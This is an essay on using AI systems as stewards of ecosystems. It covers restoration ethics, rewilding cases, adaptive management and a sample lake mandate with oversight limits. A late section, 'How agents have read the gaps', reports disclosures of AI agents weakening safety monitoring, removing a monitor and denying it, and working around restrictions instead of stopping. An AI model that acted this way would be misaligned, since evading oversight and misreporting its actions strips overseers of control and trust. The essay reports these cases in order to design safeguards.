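Research participants were cautiously interested and wanted to help design the tools. The study is a survey of possibilities, so it can't show whether AI has shifted power towards or away from anyone. Open data may conflict with local control, since a public map of rare plants can help thieves find them. A community that holds its own records and can withdraw them has more power over a steward than one that was only consulted.

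### When legitimate parties disagree

Suppose an AI steward controls a river's summer flow, and a fishing community and a group of farmers both have a legitimate claim to the water. The steward has three plans and scores each plan from 0 to 100 for each party.

| Plan | Fishing community | Farmers | Sum with equal weights | Sum with the fishing community weighted 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, mostly irrigation | 10 | 95 | 105 | 106 |
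| B, shared | 50 | 50 | 100 | 105 |
| C, mostly fish | 85 | 15 | 100 | 108.5 |

A weighted sum multiplies each party's score by a weight and adds the results. It is simple and makes the trade-off explicit. With equal weights it selects A, but increasing the fishing community's weight by 10 per cent is enough to change the selection to C. It never selects B, whatever the weights, because A or C always scores higher. The scores are also open to dispute, and each side would gain by exaggerating its losses.

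Minimum guarantees avoid such extremes. If each party must get at least 40, only B is acceptable. But if each can insist on 55, no plan is acceptable, and someone has to decide which needs are real. Economists sometimes use a method John Nash proposed in 1950, which multiplies the parties' gains over what they would have without an agreement. If both would otherwise get nothing, B scores highest, with 2,500 against 1,275 for C and 950 for A. But if the farmers' existing water rights already guarantee them 70, B and C both leave them worse off, and only A is left. The method therefore uses the present distribution of rights as its baseline, even if the fishing community lost its water unjustly.

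The third option is to refer the dispute to a human body that the parties accept. This is right when they disagree about the target itself, because a steward has no standing to decide that farmers matter more than fishers. But delay helps whoever benefits from the present arrangement, as the Waikato tribes have found. The owners should therefore set a deadline and an interim plan, for which minimum guarantees work well. They could use weighted sums only for smaller choices, such as which bank to replant first, once the body has approved the weights.

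The steward would also influence the result by describing the options, and Chapman's group worries about this agenda-setting power. Each party should be able to add plans, see the data and rerun the calculation with its own objective.

On the Wiens team's evidence, nobody can guarantee both that no barred owl will be shot and that spotted owls will survive in most of their range. A weighted sum would require agreement on how many barred owl deaths saving one species is worth, and there is no such agreement. The remaining option is to refer the decision to another body, which is roughly what happened in the United States, through an agency, the courts and the Senate. A steward could help by reporting how many birds each option would kill and what result would show that the cull was failing. The owls can't dispute the report, so the body would need someone to argue for each species, with enough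 money to hire an ecologist and the right to demand an answer.

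## How much should a steward leave alone?

Saving the spotted owl means sending shooters into the forest for decades to kill barred owls. Even someone who accepts the killing may feel that such a forest is less wild than one where spotted owls survive without help. The Wilderness Act of 1964 reflects a similar idea. It protects land "untrammeled by man", and Howard Zahniser, who drafted it, wanted the land's managers to be guardians, not gardeners. People who manage such land still argue about this, and the latest reply is *Response to the letter regarding “Guardians and gardeners”* (Boerigter, Parks and colleagues, 2026). If independence from management is part of what makes a place flourish, a steward could do everything well and still make the place worse by being there.

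### Forged paintings and restored dunes

Suppose a mining company wants to dig up a line of wild dunes and promises to put back every plant afterwards. The philosopher Robert Elliot argued in *Faking Nature* (1982) that the dunes would lose some of their value even if the company kept its promise perfectly. Part of their value comes from how they formed, and no engineer can restore that. He compared the restored dunes to a flawless copy of a Vermeer, which is worth less than the original because Vermeer didn't paint it.

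Elliot imagined a wilderness lover called John, whose captors try to deceive him. First they wire him to a machine that gives him the experience of a forest. Then they take him to a forest of plastic trees, and finally to a real one that people planted over an old strip mine. Elliot thought John would be short-changed each time, even though the last forest is alive and looks right.

Elliot's argument is a good reply to the mining company's claim that its project would cause no loss of value. It is a much weaker objection to restoring places that are already damaged. Elliot accepted that replanting a ruined dune is better than leaving it bare, and a restorer who puts up a sign explaining the work isn't passing the dune off as the original, as a forger would.

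In *The Call of the Wild* (1992), Eric Katz argued that nature has value to the extent that it escapes modification by human technology, so a technological repair removes some of the value it was meant to save. *The Big Lie*, from the same year, applied this argument to restoration. Katz distinguished artefacts, which people make to serve their own purposes, from a wild forest, which came about without anyone designing it. Because restorers design a forest to satisfy human wishes, he concluded that the result is an artefact and that making it is a form of domination. He compared restoration to putting furniture over a stain in the carpet (reproduced in the teaching notes *Eric Katz, “The Big Lie”*).

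Hettinger, in *Nature Restoration as a Paradigm for the Human Relationship with Nature*, describes a related complaint by Stanley Kane. Kane saw restorers as paternalists who control nature for its own good and decide when it will burn and which plants and animals it may have. His description also fits the work of an AI steward reasonably well.

Katz still wanted polluters to clean up after themselves. But one objection, in another version of the teaching notes, is that his theory lets him support this only for people's sake. If restoration turns nature into an artefact, nobody can restore a forest for the forest's own good. Katz could answer that the pollution had already made the forest an artefact, but then the clean-up would make it even more of one.

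Andrew Light replied in 2000 by separating two kinds of restoration. A company that uses the promise of repair to justify new damage is doing what Elliot feared. Volunteers who repair old damage are more like conservators who clean a damaged painting, which isn't considered forgery. Light also argued that restoration can free a place from control, as when people remove a weed they introduced and then let the native plants spread on their own. Donna Ladkin thought restorers could avoid domination if they worked alongside nature as co-creators, aimed at healthier land and more biodiversity, committed themselves to learning from the land, and took account of what was already happening there.

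Higgs accepted more of Katz's premise. In *Nature by Design* (2003), he agreed that restoration involves design and wanted restorers to be open about it. He also thought the work has value because it ties people to a place, so a restoration that contractors finish quickly may achieve less than one that takes volunteers years.

I think most restorers would side with Light over Katz, because the way a thing began doesn't settle what it is now. A couple may plan a child for reasons of their own, and the child still grows up with her own purposes. Similarly, once people have dug the beachgrass out of a Californian dune, the wind moves the sand without their help. Katz's complaint applies better to continuing control. A forest where somebody decides the fate of every seedling each year is less independent than one that somebody planted and left alone.

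### A winter at Oostvaardersplassen

Rewilding is supposed to reduce that control by relying on animals and natural processes. Ecologists disagree about how it differs from restoration. In *Are novel ecosystems the only novelty of rewilding?*, Klop-Toker, Clulow and colleagues (2020) list continuing human intervention among the disputed differences. They think the clearest difference is that rewilding creates novel ecosystems.

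The best-known European attempt is Oostvaardersplassen, on land that the Dutch reclaimed from water in 1968. Planners had meant the site for industry, but a marsh formed while it lay empty, and grazing geese kept parts of it open. The ecologist Frans Vera believed that large grazers had once kept much of lowland Europe half open in a similar way. Starting in 1983, managers brought in Heck cattle, bred to resemble the extinct aurochs, then Konik ponies, and red deer in 1992. The reserve covers about 5,600 hectares, but much of it is marsh, so the animals had roughly 2,000 hectares of drier land to graze. The land was fenced and had no wolves, and politicians cancelled a planned corridor that would have let the animals reach the woods of the Veluwe.

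The managers shot animals that looked too weak to last the winter, but didn't feed the herds or limit their numbers in advance. After several mild years, about 5,230 cattle, ponies and deer entered the winter of 2017 to 2018, and about 1,850 survived, a fall of 65 per cent. The state forestry service shot around nine in ten of those that died.

Protesters threw hay over the fence and some threatened the rangers. The provincial government ordered emergency feeding. A committee under Pieter van Geel then recommended cutting the herds to about 1,100 large grazers and giving them more shelter, and the province adopted the plan that summer. It later authorised shooting about 1,800 deer. The new policy began by adding to the deaths the public had objected to, but it should prevent another crash on the same scale.

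Defenders of the old policy could point out that wild herds crash too. On the Scottish island of Hirta, where nobody manages the feral Soay sheep, more than half of them have died in some winters. But the sheep on Hirta are confined by the sea, while the Dutch animals were confined by a fence that people built. A manager who shuts animals in and removes their predators has already intervened, and is responsible for what follows even without intervening again.

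The ecological results were mixed as well. White-tailed eagles began breeding there in 2006. But the grazers ate most of the bushes and young trees, so birds that need scrub lost their habitat. Large parts of the reserve became short grass instead of Vera's mosaic of woods and clearings. Vera's supporters can reasonably say that the reserve wasn't a proper test of his idea without the corridor.

Feeding the ponies would have made them better off but the reserve less wild. According to *Wilderness Morality and Value* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Joshua Duclos argues in his book on wilderness that every human intervention reduces wilderness, even one that helps animals, so reducing wilderness needn't be bad for the animals in it. A steward told to maximise both independence and welfare would need to know how much of one to give up for the other.

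### Species that need permanent care

Leaving some species alone isn't a serious option. J. Michael Scott and colleagues estimated in 2010 that 84 per cent of the species protected under the US Endangered Species Act would need continuing management even after they met their recovery goals, and called such species conservation-reliant. Habitats that depend on mowing or burning also need continuing management.

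Kirtland's warbler, a small songbird, nests mostly in Michigan, on the ground among young jack pines. Fires used to create these young stands, but people now put fires out, so foresters cut and replant blocks of pine. Cowbirds lay their eggs in the warblers' nests, so managers trapped them every year from 1972. A 1974 survey found only 167 singing males. By 2019 there were more than 2,000 pairs, and the government took the bird off the endangered list on the understanding that the planting would continue.

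Cowbird trapping turned out to be a less permanent need than planting pines. Managers scaled back the trapping from 2015, monitored the nests, and found cowbird eggs in very few. They could not have learned this from the rise in warbler numbers, because the traps and the new pine stands were both in place at the time.

The number of California condors in the wild rose for years after releases began in 1992, but Myra Finkelstein and colleagues reported in 2012 that about a fifth of the free-flying birds in California needed treatment for lead poisoning each year. Condors swallow bullet fragments in the carcasses they eat. Finkelstein's group calculated that the population would shrink without continuing treatment and releases, and called the recovery deceptive.

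A warbler singing in a planted pine seems to be flourishing, since it feeds, breeds and migrates to the Bahamas without help. Independence seems to be one good among several, and a species can do well with little of it. The drawback of losing independence is mainly practical, because the bird's future now depends on somebody paying to plant pines.

### The wildness creator

A machine might seem to offer permanent care without permanent human control. Bradley Cantrell, Laura Martin and Erle Ellis explored this idea in a 2017 paper, *Designing Autonomy*, starting from the paradox that keeping a place free of human influence takes more and more human work. According to Harvard GSD, they reviewed eight projects that already automated part of this work, including a fleet of small robots for cleaning up oil spills. They then imagined a "wildness creator" that would sustain a wild place by "enhancing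 nonhuman influences while countering all forms of human influence" (quoted in Inhabiting the Anthropocene's *Designing Autonomy*).

The system's sensors would track the water, soil, plants and animals, and a deep-learning program would compare the results of its actions to learn which worked best. It would act through machines. Nextgov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017) lists possible actions such as blocking artificial light and noise, redirecting water, destroying litter or sending drones to cull invasive species. People would set the system up, then leave it to develop its own strategies. Ellis hoped that a learning process unlike a human one might find methods conservationists would never think of, much as the AlphaGo program had found new moves in the board game Go.

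The three didn't recommend building it, and Cantrell told Nextgov that the paper was partly tongue in cheek. Ellis worried that even well-meaning managers "over-curate" wild places until everything matches what their culture thinks important. One example was the Australian robots that protect coral by killing crown-of-thorns starfish, a native species that sometimes multiplies.

But a program can't learn which actions work best until somebody defines "best". Inhabiting the Anthropocene points out that a driverless car has a destination and must obey the rules of the road, whereas the wildness creator has no comparable goal or limits. For example, it's unclear whether the system may kill some members of a native species that becomes very common. Telling it to counter human influence doesn't settle this, because that instruction still needs a baseline. On the Surrey Hills in Tasmania, the system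 might treat the return of Aboriginal burning as an influence to be stopped. In Real Life's *Decision Trees*, Jason Rhys Parry notes that Go has a clear winner, but nobody knows what a "winning" ecosystem would look like. He fears that the programmers would become "de facto ecological sovereigns", deciding which species live.

*'New Wilderness' Requires Algorithmic Transparency* (Galaz and Mouazen, 2017) makes the related objection that people must be able to see how such a system decides, because choosing among conservation goals means choosing among values. *Is AI used in conservation biology a good environmental justice strategy?* (Moyano Fernández, 2023) argues similarly that conservation has no absolute standards, so an AI system trained on conservation data may amplify the values already in that data. *In the Garden of Anthropos* (Labrou and Montsenigos, 2023) asks who would be responsible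 for stopping the system if it went wrong.

*Transparency and Control of Autonomous Wildness* (Ellis, Cantrell and Martin 2017) replied on both subjects. Control is the harder problem for autonomous wildness. People who see the system killing starfish will want to object. If they can stop it, human preferences are shaping the place again, but if they can't, a mistake could go on indefinitely. Chapman and colleagues regard this trade-off between oversight and efficacy as especially relevant to environmental uses of reinforcement learning. For a real steward the choice seems easy, because an off switch is worth the loss of some wildness.

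Higgs objected for a different reason. He told Nextgov that conservationists have learned the hard way that protection works only where people are invested in caring for their land, and he called the wildness creator "a denial of that". His objection follows from his view of restoration as a practice that people take part in. It is also practical, because a forest that nobody visits or works in may have no defenders when someone proposes a road through it.

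The wildness creator might not make a place independent. Zhang and Cantrell (2023), in *Cultivated Wildness*, describe Florida's Everglades, which look like wilderness to city dwellers even though a water authority monitors and adjusts the flow through a network of canals, pumps and gates. If a program replaced the authority's engineers, the Everglades would still depend on that network.

Zhang and Cantrell see wildness in the machines themselves. Their example is a simulated drainage system, based on one in Norfolk, Virginia, with two ponds and a valve at each outlet. Researchers trained an agent to prevent flooding and keep the ponds at a target depth, using current water levels and a day's forecast of rain and tides. After rain, it opened and closed the valves repeatedly to let out a little water at a time. This caused minor floods downstream but kept their total volume below a limit.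 Zhang and Cantrell suggest that designers could use similar agents to create small floods on purpose and so encourage new ecosystems. The strategy was unexpected, but it seems wrong to call it wild, because the agent was finding a compromise between two goals that people had chosen.

### When the forest adapts to its manager

Plants and animals would also evolve in response to the wildness creator. *Inhabiting the Anthropocene* compares this with fishing, which has led some fish to mature younger and smaller. Species might even evolve ways of getting the wildness creator to change their surroundings for them.

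Suppose a steward waters any patch where its cameras detect wilting. Plants that wilt early get more water than their neighbours. If early wilting is inherited and those plants leave 10 per cent more offspring than their neighbours in each generation, their share of the population will rise from 1 per cent to about 54 per cent in 50 generations. The steward will water more and more, and the watering will look necessary because its records will show more wilting.

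This has already happened with ordinary care. Hitoshi Araki and colleagues reported in 2007 that steelhead trout in Oregon's Hood River lost about 40 per cent of their breeding success in the wild for each generation reared in captivity. In insects, such changes can take only a few years, as they did in the tamarisk beetles that evolved as they spread south. A steward that constantly updates its methods could add to the problem, since each new method selects for different traits. Leaving some areas alone would help to preserve plants that can cope without the steward, provided that pollen from the watered areas doesn't swamp them.

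### Finding the forests that can recover by themselves

A more modest use of AI is to work out where nobody needs to intervene. Pedro Brancalion and Marcelo Medeiros argue for this in a 2026 commentary, which the Salata Institute's *To restore a forest, know when to step back* (2026) summarises. They argue that restorers too often treat a forest as a construction project. Where native forests have returned over large areas, it was often because farmers abandoned the land and the trees grew back somewhat unpredictably.

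Brancalion and Medeiros propose that people set the goals and decide when to intervene, AI interprets the data, and natural succession does much of the rebuilding. A model could combine soil, water, climate and land-use history to estimate where planting is necessary. They call this attitude "informed humility" and acknowledge that it could fail. Because data exist for only a small share of species, a model may keep recommending the same familiar trees and make forests more alike. It may also favour planting over regrowth, or recommend trees for natural grassland.

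Both men list an affiliation with Re.green, a Brazilian restoration company, on the paper (CCARBON's *Restoring forests on a large scale requires more than planting trees* gives the details). Their conclusion doesn't obviously serve that interest, since a company can charge more for planting than for waiting. It could also make credits harder to sell, because a buyer may ask what the company added to a forest that was growing back anyway.

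MORFO's *Special edition notes from five years* describes an 8,420-hectare site in the Atlantic Forest that the company divided into 132 sub-zones after satellite and field surveys. It left about 16 per cent of the site, or some 1,350 hectares, untreated because trees were already returning there. This is the company's own account, and only later surveys can show whether it chose the right hectares. *All Reforestation Methods Can Support Tropical Tree Diversity Recovery*, a 2026 study by Boeschoten, Guillemot, Brancalion and colleagues, found that the methods differ in which species come back. Land that recovers unaided may therefore still become a different forest from the one its owners wanted.

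A model that predicts whether a site will recover unaided needn't be very accurate to be useful. Suppose planting a hectare costs 3,000 dollars, while fencing it and monitoring it for five years costs 300. If the site hasn't recovered by then, the owners plant it. Waiting is cheaper on average if the chance of unaided recovery is above 10 per cent. If the delay lets grass take over and adds 1,500 dollars to the later planting, the chance has to be above 40 per cent. A model that can distinguish a 5 per cent site from a 60 per cent site would save a good deal of money, and the steward's taste would shape the forest less.

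### Does it need less help than before?

Katz's question about artefacts has no test that a field team could run, but the owners of a forest can check whether it needs less intervention each year to stay in the same condition. The last part matters. Here are three invented sites, each measured ten years apart:

| Site | Hours of work per year | Native plant species per plot |
|---|---|---|
| Replanted forest | 400, then 40 | 12, then 30 |
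| Weedy forest | 400, then 40 | 12, then 3 |
| Hay meadow | 60, then 60 | 35, then 35 |

Work fell equally in the two forests, probably because the trees are shading out weeds in the first and probably because the steward has given up in the second. A murky lake needs no work to stay murky. The meadow will always need mowing, and a steward that treated that need as a failure would let the meadow turn into scrub.

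The owners should count the machines' actions as well as people's hours, because a drone that pulls weeds every night may eliminate the wage bill without making the forest any more independent. They should also be careful about rewarding a decline in intervention, since a steward paid for doing less can neglect the site. Paying by the hour has a different problem, because the contractor then has no reason to discover that the work is unnecessary.

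Stopping work on a few randomly chosen plots for some years gives better evidence than the trend alone, as pausing cowbird trapping did in Michigan. If those plots stay in good condition, the owners can stop elsewhere. This test suits weeding better than treating condors for lead, where a pause would kill birds to confirm what blood tests already show. Condors would need less care if hunters were persuaded to switch to lead-free ammunition.

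A rising need for work is informative even where nobody expects the site to sustain itself. If a meadow that used to need one cut a year now needs two, nitrogen is probably reaching it from a neighbour's fertiliser or from polluted air, and a third cut won't stop it.

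## What can be carried over into an AI steward's instructions?

Adaptive management is a way to learn deliberately what managers might otherwise discover by accident, such as a change in a meadow that now needs two cuts a year. The Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling and his colleagues developed it in the 1970s, and Lynch's team joined it to the Resist-Accept-Direct framework. Managers agree on what they want and write down their rival beliefs about how the system works. They choose an action, predict its result under each belief, monitor what happens, and give more weight to the beliefs whose predictions were accurate. Then they choose again, usually a year later.

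### Why so many programmes stalled

Suppose the managers of a murky lake give equal weight to two explanations. If farms supply most of the phosphorus, a year of reduced fertiliser has a 60 per cent chance of producing a clear fall. If the mud on the lake bed supplies most of it, the chance is 20 per cent. The managers cut the fertiliser and phosphorus falls. Their new weight on the farms is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

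and a second such year would raise it to 0.9. But the two weights always add up to one. If the real cause is a leaking sewer, the managers will still grow confident in one of two wrong explanations.

The US Fish and Wildlife Service has regulated duck hunting in this way since 1995, and its weights have shifted a good deal as the counts came in. Few other programmes have got so far. Carl Walters, who helped to develop the method, reviewed 25 attempts on rivers and coasts in 1997. Only seven had led to large experiments, and he thought only two of those were well designed. Managers had seen experiments as costly and risky, and both they and the scientists had defended their existing programmes. Martin Westgate and colleagues (2013) found 54 projects whose published accounts claimed to use adaptive management. Only 13 could back the claim with monitoring data and a record of what managers had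 changed as a result. (Agencies don't publish everything, so the true record may be somewhat better.)

*Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* (Chapman, Xu and colleagues, 2023) blames the mathematics as well as the institutions. Scientists monitored the Tallapoosa River below a hydropower dam for nearly a decade to find the best pattern of water releases. To make the calculation possible, they reduced the river's many species and the interests of boaters and the power company to three states of the river and four patterns of flow. People still disagree about how much water to release. In Delaware Bay, where migrating shorebirds called red knots depend on horseshoe crabs, the proposed schemes for limiting the crab harvest compared only two models. The duck programme's models leave out climate change and fit the birds less well as the climate warms.

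Chapman and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning has nearly the same structure. The number of ducks is the state, this year's quota is the action, the long-term harvest is the reward, and the rule for setting quotas is the policy. The main difference is that some learning programs work without a model of the ducks, as the agent that set quotas for the simulated fishery did without a model of the fish. This lets them handle far more states and actions than the Tallapoosa team could. Training in many different simulated rivers also makes them less likely to depend on the quirks of one. The researchers suggest borrowing other ideas too, such as having the program defer to a person when it is very uncertain.

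An AI steward could remove the limits on computation, but probably not the obstacles that stopped most programmes. Chapman and colleagues list shifting goals, departing managers and political change among these obstacles. An AI steward won't retire, but its developer may replace the underlying model every few months, which is faster than agencies replace their managers. If the steward's goal is a fixed reward function, the goal won't shift, but it won't improve either. In reinforcement learning, the reward normally stays fixed while the policy changes, whereas the managers of a real lake can decide that they were wrong to want a bathing beach. Some methods infer a reward from people's behaviour, but they work less well in places that people have damaged unintentionally. So besides the cycle that updates the policy, the owners need a slower one in which people revise the goal.

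In *Shaping the future of ecological restoration*, Almeida (who works for the restoration company MORFO), de Assis and colleagues go further. They want flexible goals to be a core part of restoration from the start instead of a correction when something fails. That seems right for a warming climate. But flexible goals also make it easier for a contractor to change a goal it is about to miss, so the owners have to control when and how the goal can change.

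### A specimen mandate

Here is a short mandate for an AI steward that manages a hypothetical lake and the farmland that drains into it. The lake is shallow and murky, with a small town on its shore. The steward can read sensors, work the gate at the outlet, hire contractors and pay farmers from a fund.

1. The target is the lake as it would be today if sewage and fertiliser had never enriched it. An independent ecologist describes that lake, using mud cores, the angling club's records and three less damaged lakes nearby, and updates the description for climate change every five years.
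2. The steward tries to bring the indicators in the table within their ranges and keep them there. It reports each one separately. The county laboratory takes the measurements.
3. The steward may move the gate between two marked levels, pull up weeds on an agreed list, and pay farmers an agreed rate to leave strips beside streams unfertilised. It must ask the board before it removes fish, dredges, or spends more than 20,000 dollars on one job. It may recommend releasing a living thing or treating the water with chemicals, but may not arrange either. It asks about anything not mentioned here. The same limits apply to contractors and other software that it employs.
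4. Every request gives the last date on which approval would be useful, and the ecologist checks the date. If nobody answers, the steward keeps to last year's routine.
5. The board reviews the target if a new species turns up in two yearly surveys running, or if an indicator stays outside its range for three years despite full use of the agreed measures. Until the board decides, the steward works to the old target.
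6. Only the board may change this mandate. The town, the farmers, the anglers and the people downstream choose its nine members. A change needs six votes and 60 days' public notice. Any member may stop the steward at once, and the town's engineer then works the gate.

| Indicator | Now | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Summer phosphorus, micrograms per litre | 80 | 25 to 50 |
| Depth at which a white disc disappears from view | 0.4 m | At least 1.2 m |
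| Share of lake bed under native water plants | 5% | 40 to 75% |
| Native fish species in the autumn survey | 7 | At least 9 |
| Years in ten when the water meadows flood | 1 | 3 to 6 |
| Days a year when the bathing beach is closed | 60 | At most 5 |

The last row is included for the town's sake. A review cited by Almeida and colleagues found that 94 per cent of 301 articles on assessing restoration projects used only ecological measures.

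### Three events at the lake

In the second year, an angler finds zebra mussels on a mooring rope. These small Eurasian mussels travel on boats and multiply fast. The mandate clearly forbids the steward to poison them. Killing mussels isn't on its list, so it should ask the board at once. But under clause 5 the board need not review anything until a second yearly survey finds the mussels, and by then they will probably be everywhere. When divers found a related pest, the black-striped mussel, in marinas at Darwin in 1999, the authorities closed the marinas, poisoned the water and got rid of it within weeks. A careful board would let one confirmed sighting trigger a review and agree on the response beforehand.

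The indicators are also misleading here. Zebra mussels filter the water, so the lake may get clearer and its plants may spread, but they smother the native mussels, which aren't in the table. A steward that went only by its ranges would welcome the zebra mussels. Clause 1 helps, since nobody would expect Eurasian mussels in an undamaged version of this lake. It would also allow a southern dragonfly that flew north as the summers warmed. But it doesn't settle what to do about a southern fish that somebody brought to the lake in a bucket, if the fish would have arrived by itself in fifty years.

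By the sixth year, phosphorus has fallen only to 70, and the steward suspects that the mud is releasing it. The steward may not adopt an easier target, however good its evidence is. It reports that the trigger has been met, and the board can then choose whether to resist, accept or direct the change. But the trigger is badly designed. Even a lake recovering well, by 5 per cent a year, would need about nine years to get from 80 to 50, so the board would have to hold a review after three years although nothing was wrong. It would be better to have the ecologist forecast the recovery at the start, and to call a review when the lake falls well behind the forecast.

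"Full use of the agreed measures" is harder to repair. Suppose the steward offered every farmer the agreed rate and half of them refused. The steward did all it was allowed to do, but half the fertiliser still reaches the lake. The board has to decide whether to count this as a failure of the lake to recover or a failure of the payment to attract enough farmers.

In March of the seventh year, the steward recommends treating the whole lake with an aluminium salt, which binds phosphorus into the mud. Nobody can remove the aluminium afterwards, and a wrong dose can make the water acidic enough to kill fish. The board does not meet until June, but the steward says the work must start by 10 April, before the algae bloom, or their shade will kill the lake's last bed of a rare stonewort, a plant-like alga that needs clear water.

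Under clauses 3 and 4, the steward doesn't treat the lake, even if the stonewort dies. That answer is clear but might be wrong. The ecologist's check on the date matters most at this point. Stonewort spores can survive in mud for decades, so losing the bed may not mean losing the species from the lake, and the deadline may be less firm than the steward thought. The treatment would also leave aluminium in the lake permanently, while the water might clear only temporarily. Brian Huser and colleagues (2016) studied 114 lakes treated with aluminium and found that the benefit lasted about 21 years on average in deep lakes but less than six in shallow ones.

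If the ecologist confirms the date, the mandate has a gap. The board could fill it by naming three members who can meet within two days. They might approve a trial in one netted-off bay, which would keep most of the option value of waiting. They would need to have thought about aluminium beforehand, because two days is too short to learn about it from the system proposing to use it.

### What developers tell their models now

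A steward built on a commercial language model would come with rules from its developer. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The revision of 29 October 2026 is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to what people intend and open to their oversight. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) summarises faithfulness as understanding what people want instead of following instructions word for word.

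At the lake, that would help with the mussels, because a steward that understood why the board wanted clear water wouldn't report the invasion as an improvement. The treatment is a harder case, because the steward might predict, perhaps correctly, that the board would approve it after a full discussion. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a passage of the Spec that addresses this. The passage warns against a model that only follows instructions literally and against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out what a person has overlooked, but it may not treat its forecast of the person's decision as a decision already made. So the steward should send the board its best case for the treatment and leave the salt in the warehouse, as it would under the mandate.

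Other parts of the Spec would also be useful at the lake. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a model shouldn't treat a single request as a lasting preference, so a board that once let the steward open the gate early hasn't approved it for every spring. Inferred preferences never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. In one of the Spec's examples, an agent pays bills automatically but asks first when the bank details have changed. A steward could likewise carry on with routine work and ask when something looks different. Mowshowitz also notes a new warning against getting round a restriction by delegating the work, which the last sentence of clause 3 is meant to prevent.

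The board's mandate should go in at the developer's level, above the people who give the steward its daily jobs. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes an order of authority in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct an application within them, and users direct the work within both. The revision moved the rule on controlling side effects down to the users' level, so a user can explicitly waive it. If the board's mandate were just another message from a user, a contractor with access to the steward might be able to tell it to ignore the fish.

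Before the revision, OpenAI wrote in *our approach to the model spec* that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants models "to pursue autonomously". Similarly, a healthy lake is the board's goal. The steward works towards it through the mandate and has no separate licence to act against the board to save the lake. This arrangement will have a drawback whenever the board is wrong, as it may be about the stonewort. The arrangement also gives no say to anyone outside the chain of command. Under the Spec, models should take care over people their actions affect, but a village downstream can't instruct the steward, so the mandate gives the village seats on the board.

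Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't show a model what to do in difficult cases. The events at the lake suggest that the complaint is fair. Specifying what a steward should do when it has asked and nobody is there to answer is much harder than agreeing that it should ask before a major step.

Microsoft's draft is stricter on that point. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, reports that it was published on 14 September 2026 and sets behavioural boundaries for the company's own models. According to THE Journal's report that month, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the job, and a model must fail a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. The rule would settle the stonewort case in one line. But it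 is less clear what "failing the task" means when the task is to look after a lake every day than when it is to book a flight. A steward that stopped moving the gate in a wet spring would flood the town. Under clause 4, it therefore falls back on last year's routine, and under clause 6, a named person works the gate if the board switches the steward off.

### How agents have read the gaps

Recent disclosures provide some evidence of what agents do when their instructions leave something out. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Constantin reports that one of them removed a monitor and then denied doing so. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. In most cases, the model had met a restriction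 and worked around it instead of stopping.

These cases come from computing tasks, and the companies didn't publish them as a sample of all their agents' work, so they don't show how often agents behave this way. A steward might behave better on a lake. But the cases do show that an owner can't count on an agent to treat actions its instructions don't mention as forbidden. Suppose the lake's steward has permission to maintain the sensors, and one that keeps reporting high phosphorus looks faulty. Switching it off might count as maintenance, but would also remove the unfavorable readings. The mandate tries to prevent this by requiring the steward to ask before doing anything the mandate doesn't cover, and by having the county laboratory take the measurements that count.

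OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, so wording alone isn't enough. The owners should make the most important limits physical. The steward can't treat the lake if a person holds the key to the barge, and it can't spend more than $20,000 if the bank requires a second signature above that amount. An impact penalty in training might also make the steward more cautious, but it wouldn't replace these controls.

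### Where a lake is a poor guide

A lake is a fairly easy case for this approach. It has a clear boundary, a few causes of trouble that ecologists understand, and similar lakes nearby for comparison. People have proposed much wider duties for AI systems, and some of the mandate's assumptions fail when the steward is looking after a town or an economy.

The most important difference, which came up over human flourishing, is that people can speak for themselves. A town's residents can also vote, sue, ignore the steward or move away, so the steward has much less need of a reference model. Some of the restorers' tools would also be unacceptable in a town. Restorers routinely remove species that weren't there before the damage, but a steward that tried to return a neighbourhood to the mix of people it had in 1950 would be expelling families. The past composition of a human community isn't a legitimate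 target in the way that a past composition of plants may be, so nobody should copy clause 1 into a mandate for a town.

A steward that describes the options can still influence people's answers, so a right to refuse is worth more when they have another source of information about what they are refusing.

No economy or city is undamaged, so there is nothing like the three better lakes to copy. Economists have found a partial substitute. To estimate what terrorism had cost the Basque Country, Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal (2003) combined other Spanish regions, about 85 per cent Catalonia and 15 per cent Madrid, into an artificial comparison that matched the Basque economy before the violence. Income per person in the real Basque Country then fell about 10 per cent behind this comparison. This is a good estimate of what would have happened without terrorism, but it doesn't show how rich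 or equal the Basque Country ought to be, and adding more regions wouldn't turn it into a target. The ecologists' methods for measuring a manager's effect therefore carry over better than their methods for choosing a goal.

People also adapt to a manager much faster than most organisms do, because they can read its rules. The tamarisk beetles needed several years to evolve past the limit that officials were relying on. In 1989 Mexico City banned each car from the roads one weekday a week, based on its number plate. Lucas Davis (2008) found no sign that the air had improved, and he found evidence that drivers had got round the ban by buying additional cars, many of them old and dirty. The same problem arises even at the lake, because farmers know what the steward pays for. If it pays only for strips on the most polluted streams, a farmer beside a fairly clean one has a reason to be careless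 about pollution.

The results of an experiment on people therefore go out of date sooner. The board can learn from a trial of unfertilised strips how phosphorus moves through soil, and that finding will still hold in ten years. The trial also shows how many farmers accept 300 dollars a hectare, but that number may change by next spring. Adaptive management can handle this if the managers repeat the trial, but the weights from the murky lake would keep changing.

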